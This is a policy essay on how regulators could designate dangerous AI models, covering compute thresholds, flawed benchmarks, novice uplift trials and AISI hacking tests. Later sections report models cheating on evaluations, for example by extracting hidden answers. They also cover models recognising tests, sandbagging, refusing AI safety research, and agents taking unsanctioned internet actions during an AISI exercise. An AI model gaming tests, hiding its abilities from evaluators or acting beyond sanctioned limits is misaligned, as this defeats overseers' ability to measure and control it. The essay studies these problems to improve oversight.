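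The Commission might have treated the two models as one if the large model's developer had also made the small one, because it counts a provider's later work as part of the original model. But a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%.

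So nobody has to notify the Commission about the small model, and the Commission would have to learn of it some other way, such as an alert from the scientific panel. Most of the criteria in the annex would count against designating it, because the model is small and cheap, handles only text and has few users. Capability tests would show the danger, but the Commission would still have to find that one dangerous skill made the model equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the company's lawyers would certainly dispute that.

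### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Distillation is only one way to get more ability from less training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed to train a comparable one by up to about a factor of ten, and recommends that regulators account for this. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that every developer needs. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that they have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, an ability that requires 10²⁵ training operations now would require about 6 × 10²³ in three years.

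Developers can also use more computation when the model answers a question, which adds nothing to its training total. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, worked through problems before replying and did better when it had longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

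In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used simulations to estimate the computing power needed for voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion, disinformation botnets and similar campaigns. Criminals could run nearly all of them with small open models on consumer hardware. These harms are serious but mostly much smaller than the disasters that compute thresholds are meant to address, so the finding is a better argument for adding other rules than for dropping the threshold.

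Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more and more small companies with ordinary models. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, because lowering it to cover more of the efficient, dangerous models would also cover even more harmless ones, and raising it would exempt more of both.

A cut-off also gives developers a reason to stay under it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, observes that companies already want to spend less on compute, whereas most want to grow, which is a point in favour of thresholds based on company size. A developer that stays under a compute threshold by training less gets a weaker model, and the public loses nothing. But it may instead find a more efficient method or choose a convenient way to count. The Commission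 accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### Choosing which models to test

Most defenders of compute accept much of this. Heim and Koessler want compute used only to select models for closer scrutiny, with capability tests then determining what safeguards each model needs. A developer might have to secure a model's weights as soon as it crossed the compute threshold, but could loosen that security if the tests found no dangerous capabilities. Koessler and colleagues likewise say that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and can't replace one another.

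There is a precedent in pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough risk assessment only if it does.

A filter like this can be wrong about many individual models and still be useful, provided that dangerous abilities appear in the largest models first. For general-purpose models, that has mostly been true. The regulator then learns of a new danger while only a few companies can build a model that poses it, and governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare. If algorithms keep improving at the rate above, a developer with a tenth of the compute will catch up in about two and a half years, though distillation could make that much shorter.

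The filter works less well once dangerous abilities have spread to small models. In the invented example, testing the 30 largest models found 9 of the 10 hazardous ones. If 5 of those 10 were small models, the same 30 tests would miss half.

The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But biological design tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether more compute reliably makes these tools more capable, since the quality of the data matters much more. Inspectors would also have trouble checking how much of a model's training data was biological.

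Neither compute nor company size shows whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, so someone still has to judge that. Under the EU's rules, the companies most likely to build a dangerous model still test their own models, although they can no longer avoid the stricter rules by not testing.

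## Whether test scores predict real-world harm

Once a regulator has chosen which models to test, it has to decide what the scores mean. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on a quiz about growing viruses. To conclude that the model is dangerous, the regulator has to make three inferences:

- From answers to ability: the model got the questions right because it knows how to grow viruses.
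- From ability to a person's success: a novice who asks the model for help will grow a virus, and wouldn't have managed it otherwise.
- From success to harm: people who want to hurt others will use this help, and will get through the rest of an attack as well.

Each inference can fail separately. In the bread example, a model could do well on the fermentation quiz because somebody had posted the answers online. It could understand fermentation and still be no use to a beginner who kills the yeast with boiling water. A beginner who bakes one good loaf may not be able to run a bakery.

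### Faulty questions

The clearest evidence on faulty questions comes from coding tests, because the questions are public and people have checked them. OpenAI tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework, though writing code isn't dangerous in itself.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and a program then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem and removing the flawed ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many flawed problems remained. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function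 to have a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to different bugs.

Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the set. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so progress had slowed partly because scores had little room left to rise.

Other faults push scores up. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording for at least some problems, so those problems had been in the models' training data.

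OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Many are too strict, but some accept incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that top score must have come from broken ones. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

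Such faults could shift a designation threshold without the developer knowing, even if the test still ranked models in the right order. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60 out of 100 on a hacking test, but 20 questions are impossible and 10 are so lax that any model passes them. To reach 60, a model has to solve 50 of the 70 sound questions, so the real threshold is 71% of the sound questions. If 10 questions were impossible and 20 were lax, it would be 57%.

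These faults went unnoticed for a long time even though the tests were public and the whole industry used them. Far fewer people can check a private virology test or the NSA's classified benchmark, so similar faults there may be harder to find.

### Novices who outscore virologists

Models do extremely well on written biology tests. By early 2025, o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets longer tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading models match or beat experts on those too. Its developers also ran a physical test, in which a small OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. That is better evidence of ability than a written test score, though it is a single demonstration.

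*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can get this knowledge out of the models. The study gave 57 people tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025 and the internet, and others could use only the internet. Ten people without a science background switched between the two conditions.

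The headline result, that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times and still a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

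Two other results are less alarming. The best model often did better alone than with a novice using it, scoring 49.2% against 25.3% on a molecular biology test. Novices failed to draw on much of the model's ability, even though the test involved no lab work. And on a long virology design task, novices with models did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). That result is shaky, because some models refused to help and part of the instructions was missing. The researchers suspect that the models gave no advantage because every participant had been given the key scientific paper. If so, the models' advantage comes mostly from helping people find the paper.

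### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI models help novices do hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

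The participants were taught no biology. They got safety training, a four-hour lesson on using language models, and a list of goals, such as keeping human cells alive while transferring them to fresh containers three times. They chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was only a carrier for a gene that makes cells glow green. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

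The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from somewhat reducing novices' chance of success to more than doubling it.

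The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The trial is stronger evidence if the regulator measures the effect in percentage points. A standard calculation from the trial's numbers puts the effect on completing the core tasks between about −10 and +7 points, which excludes the 25-point rise that Raman and colleagues would treat as intolerable. But they would apply that threshold to any relevant stage of an attack, and for growing cells alone the interval runs from about −2 to +28. So the trial isn't quite enough to show that even the models of 2025 fall below their threshold.

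Participants started with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. All four models now have stronger successors.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the gap between written test results and laboratory results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation because watching someone handle cells probably teaches more than reading about it.

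But the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks in November 2026. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, which they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 had asked for the right ones. Many of them, however, had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

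If the other 31 had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have made a big difference.

This finding also casts doubt on the written tests. Models that beat virologists on troubleshooting questions often gave novices the wrong answer to a problem that required no hands-on work. Novices also ask vaguer questions than the experts who write tests. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

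In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on their own laboratory experience. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

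By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller exercise in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with an early version of Beam and some with an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 things it would need to work, and the Beam group scored lower. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The moving baseline described earlier is also a problem here, because Beam could be less helpful than Kimi K3 and still be hazardous. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

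### From a finished virus to an outbreak

A trial wouldn't measure real-world harm even if every novice succeeded. The participants in Boston were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did each task separately. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials without raising suspicion, combine all the steps, and release the result.

Small gains at each stage could compound over such a sequence. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance at each one, so that about 3% of attempts succeed overall. A model that multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.42 would raise the overall rate to 18%, nearly six times as high. If the model helped with only one stage, the overall rate would rise to 4.4%. If the attacker could not obtain the materials, help with the biology would not make the attack succeed.

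The trial shows little sign of this kind of compounding. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9-fold, but Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

There is hardly any data for the last inference, from success to harm, so people rely on forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. So they thought much of the extra ability would never turn into harm, but a doubled risk of an epidemic would still be terrible. These numbers are very uncertain. Before learning the results of the Boston trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models would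 complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Predicting harm from hacking tests requires one less inference, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself. If it can break into a network, it doesn't matter whether a novice could follow its instructions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include scouting the network, stealing login details, moving from one machine to another and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

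In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

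The simulated company has no security staff trying to stop the attack and lacks many of the defensive tools that real companies use. The model is also not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, someone might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that nobody can be sure from this test how it would do against good defences. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder.

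Models have since broken into real systems. The unreleased OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face in July faced whatever defences the company had, so it is harder to dismiss high scores on simulations as artificial. But it was a different model from the one AISI tested, and one break-in doesn't show how often such attacks would work. Estimating that would also require counting failed attempts, which are much less likely to make the news.

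### What ten attempts can show

AISI's results are also imprecise because ten attempts are very few. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

If a law designated any model that completes the simulation more than half the time, neither result would establish whether the law applied, because both intervals include 50%. With ten attempts, a model would need at least nine successes to be clearly above 50%, or at most one to be clearly below it. Testers would need roughly 200 attempts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 200 attempts could use up to 20 billion tokens for one model on one test.

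These results alone don't make it certain that the newer version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of about 50%, the newer one would come out ahead by three or more successes about 13% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. Counting steps also helps, because a pass-or-fail score treats an attempt that ends at step 2 the same as one that ends at step 31, which shows more ability.

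The intervals account for luck across ten attempts on this particular network, but the model might do much better or much worse on a different one. More attempts on the same network wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

For some purposes, though, three successes in ten attempts are enough, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. At a 30% success rate, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time, and at a 7% rate the chance is still about half. The first failed attempt might alert a real company's defenders, so repeated attempts work best for an attacker with many possible targets. Ten attempts therefore make it much easier to apply a rule based on whether a model can do something at all than a rule with a 50% threshold.

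### Twenty models and an imperfect test

Suppose a regulator tests 20 models, of which 4 are hazardous. The test catches 75% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Designated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The test classifies 15 of the 20 models correctly, but most of the models it designates as hazardous are harmless. Before the test, a model has a 20% chance of being hazardous. That chance rises to 43% if the test designates the model and falls to about 8% if the test clears it.

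The test's usefulness depends on the earlier formula's *M*, the harm from a miss, and *B*, the harm from a needless burden. If *M* is more than 12 times *B*, even an 8% chance justifies designation, so the regulator should designate all 20 models without using the test. If *M* is less than about 1.3 times *B*, it should designate none of them. The test changes the decision only when the ratio is between those two values. People who think a missed bioweapon model would be a hundred times worse than a needless delay should therefore want a much better test, or strict rules for every frontier model.

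The regulator could also lower the pass mark. If the test then caught all four hazardous models but flagged eight harmless ones, there would be one fewer miss and four more needless designations. The change would be worthwhile if *M* is more than four times *B*.

The results get much worse when hazardous models are rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, 10 of them hazardous, the original test would flag about 255 models, of which only 7 or 8 would be hazardous. The same test would flag about 12 of the 30 largest models, which include 9 hazardous ones, and about 7 of those flagged would be hazardous. This is another reason to use compute as a first filter.

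Nobody knows the error rates of real dangerous-capability tests. Measuring them would require already knowing which models are hazardous, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Hidden abilities make this even harder. A test may miss an ability because testers put too little effort into drawing it out or because the model recognises that it is being tested.

Laboratory trials can provide a partial check. One of the Boston trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year to validate the quicker tests that developers run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading written biology tests. Finding people to run it was a bigger problem than the money, because the work took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

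If a trial finds after release that a model is more dangerous than the quick tests suggested, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards. The METR post acknowledges that the plan doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models.

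## Whether a low test score shows that a model is safe

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the skill. It may have run out of computing budget, lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, or refused to try.

The difference between failing a test and being unable to do the task matters most for a rule that exempts models with low scores, as SB 1047's original exemption would have done. If the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, such a rule can exempt a hazardous model and label it safe.

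In the earlier example of 20 models, a model that the test cleared had about an 8% chance of being hazardous, down from 20% before testing. If weak elicitation cut the share of hazardous models the test caught from 75% to 40%, that chance would be about 17%, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from testing the model.

Success isn't perfect proof of a capability either, because a model can exploit a fault in the test. Testers can check for this by reading the record of what the model did, but after a failure they can't try every tool, prompt and budget that might have led to success.

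### One model, two scores

The clearest measurement of how much the setup affects a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests general ability, not weapons or hacking skills. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

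The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

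Scores in the standard harness also depended on the reasoning effort setting. ARC Prize tried six levels, and the scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7%. The model scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, twice its score at "low". In the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. A tester who had tried only low effort in the standard harness would have reported less than a fifth of the score the model reached in the other one.

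ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows fair comparisons between companies. A regulator would like fair comparisons too, but an attacker will use whatever setup works best. The highest credible score is therefore a better guide to whether a model is hazardous than the score under a common setup, even if that means testing each company's model differently.

Most gaps are probably smaller than this one. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says better access to tools consistently raised scores on the institute's hacking tests.

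### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
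|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

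All three ways of handling cheating have problems. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, but nobody knows whether it could have. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits the model with programming skill it didn't show, though a regulator worried about hacking might find the cheating itself informative. Leaving out those attempts removes all the data for several of the most useful long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

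If a law designated models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol's designation would depend on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it depends more on OpenAI's scores and the trend than on METR's own test.

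More than one tester has found models cheating. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that Britain's AISI studied tried to cheat on its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated them, and AISI knows of no case that they missed. Reading transcripts is slow. An earlier AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, some dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to read them all.

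### Running out of tokens

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task, and a model that reaches the cap fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of raising the cap. On AISI's short hacking exercises, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. (AISI uses a stricter definition than METR, requiring success 80% of the time.) No model completed the 32-step simulated attack described earlier until it had at least 30 million tokens.

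A cap on tokens affects long tasks most. AISI finds that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. A capped test is therefore least reliable for long attacks that a model carries out on its own, which worry regulators most.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI estimates that the trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that keeps the old cap will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

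More tokens don't always help, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, compares the usual token budgets for several tests with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

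If a model's score is still rising when the test's token budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A low score that has stopped rising is better evidence of inability, but it isn't conclusive, because the model might score higher with a different harness.

The researchers also let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. Someone attacking a computer network gets this kind of feedback immediately, such as when a password works or fails. Someone growing a virus may wait days to find out whether an attempt worked. A single-attempt test is therefore more likely to understate the danger in hacking than in biology.

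### Refusals, and what happens after release

Suppose a model gets 100 questions about pathogens, refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45% if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers and 75% if the tester leaves them out. With a threshold of 60%, the model would be exempt under the first method and designated as hazardous under the second. The 75% could also overstate the model's ability, since it may have refused the questions it would have found hardest.

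Models sometimes refuse tasks in real tests, and a tester who looks only at the final score could easily mistake a refusal for inability. The AISI case study of 6,390 transcripts lists refusals and faulty tool use among its quality problems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported that two of the four models tested frequently refused to help with AI safety research.

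A low score can also be accurate when the tester records it and out of date a year later. Users connect a released model to better tools, and they can afford longer runs as tokens get cheaper. If they have the weights, they can also train it further. Removing dangerous material from the training data lowers a model's ability, not just its willingness to answer, but further training may restore that ability. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A regulator should therefore exempt an open-weight model only if it still scores low after testers have tried to retrain it.

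### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

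This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act on it. Part of the result reflects writing style. All the models judged text by Anthropic's Claude to be more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in their answers. The researchers corrected for some of this.

Other researchers check whether models mention being tested in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The companies used different models and tests, so the levels aren't comparable. The true rates could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

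*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Alignment tests examine whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and a model that detects a test might behave better during it. Li and colleagues cite several studies that give this concern some support. When researchers changed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed too.

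A model's ability to recognise a test is a less direct problem for capability tests, because it lowers the score only if the model then performs worse. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, but the model spoiled the measurement by cheating to get a higher score.

### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for a model deliberately doing worse than it can. AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when a prompt tells them to, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This finding does not show that models sandbag without instructions.

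So far, AISI hasn't caught a model sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) in its ordinary tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of data from the institute's past test runs, across many models and tasks, which found no overt signs of sandbagging but did find some evaluation awareness and "soft refusals". Souly and colleagues looked for a related behaviour, sabotage of safety research, and found no confirmed cases in the four models they tested.

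These results are reassuring only to the extent that researchers can detect sandbagging. AISI's researchers were surprised to find that their detection methods worked less well on a larger model and a harder task. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a later AISI paper, evaluates ten methods because undetected sandbagging could lead to wrong decisions about safety.

METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because a company that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is fair, but it puts developers in an odd position, since both good and bad behaviour can count against a model. METR's solution is deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

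*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. To do this, developers might have to give up more efficient designs that reason in a form people can't read. IAPS also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software that tested them, a practice that would be easy to restrict.

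On present evidence, a regulator should worry first about ordinary causes of low scores, such as harnesses, token budgets and scoring rules. These have changed results by large, measured amounts, whereas nobody appears to have measured a loss of points from unprompted sandbagging in a released model. Sandbagging is still worth looking for, because the methods for detecting it are weak and the evidence could change.

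### Testing without safeguards

The simplest way to stop refusals from lowering a score is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

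The drawback is that the testers are then running a dangerous model. To measure what a capable human attacker could do with models, AISI gave them internet access in July 2026 and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On July 28, AISI says, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. The agents targeted real people and organisations but failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

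Testers could avoid such incidents by cutting off the internet, but the model may then fail tasks that a real attacker's model would complete. A realistic copy of the internet would be a good but expensive compromise. American agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for anyone training or testing such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices include strict lists of permitted network connections, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Smaller testing firms may struggle to afford this security.

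### Reporting how hard the testers tried

A regulator who knows only that a model scored 40% on a hacking test can't tell whether the model ran out of tokens. Developers could report each score with the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts, how often the model refused and how they treated cheating. They could also show how the score changes with the token budget, as AISI recommends. A regulator could then treat a score that levels off at 40% differently from one that is still rising.

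Recording this takes little extra work, since a careful tester will already have written most of it down. Measuring the whole curve is more expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that one full set of AISI-style hacking tests requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. That is up to almost 27 billion tokens, or about $53,500 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The paper also found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. But a regulator most needs to know which new tasks a new model will solve, and the paper warns that this is hard to predict.

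Better reporting can show that a test was weak but not what a stronger test would have found, so the regulator still has to decide what to do about the model.

### Safety margins and repeat tests

One answer is to leave a safety margin by setting the threshold below the level that is dangerous. The measured effects give some idea of how large the margin should be. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person 14 hours, but tests models with only 2.5 million tokens. Going by AISI's figures for the best models, the regulator would have to set the threshold at tasks that take a person about 2 hours.

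A wide margin causes false alarms. A model that manages 2 hours with the small budget might manage only 3 with the large one, and the rule would still designate it. On a test like HealthBench, where extra tokens make almost no difference, a sevenfold margin would be far too wide. The margin should therefore depend on the test and on how thoroughly the developer ran it. One safety framework, as summarised by METR, similarly bases its margins on the level of uncertainty. A developer that pays for the 50-million-token runs would get a smaller margin, which would also give it a reason to test thoroughly.

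Repeat testing deals with improvements after release. CAISI's agreements already allow it to retest models once they are public. If a regulator ran the full set of hacking tests on 30 models twice a year, the tokens would cost about $3.2 million at the invented price, before paying anyone to read the transcripts. The regulator could save money by retesting only when a much better harness or tool appears. Retesting also means that a company could build a product on an exempt model and later find that the stricter rules apply. As with late results from laboratory trials, the regulator may learn too late that an open-weight model is dangerous.

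### When nobody can rule a capability out

The most cautious approach, which OpenAI took with GPT-6 Astra, is to designate a model unless the developer can show that it lacks the dangerous ability. If this were the general rule, weak tests would lead to false alarms instead of missed hazardous models.

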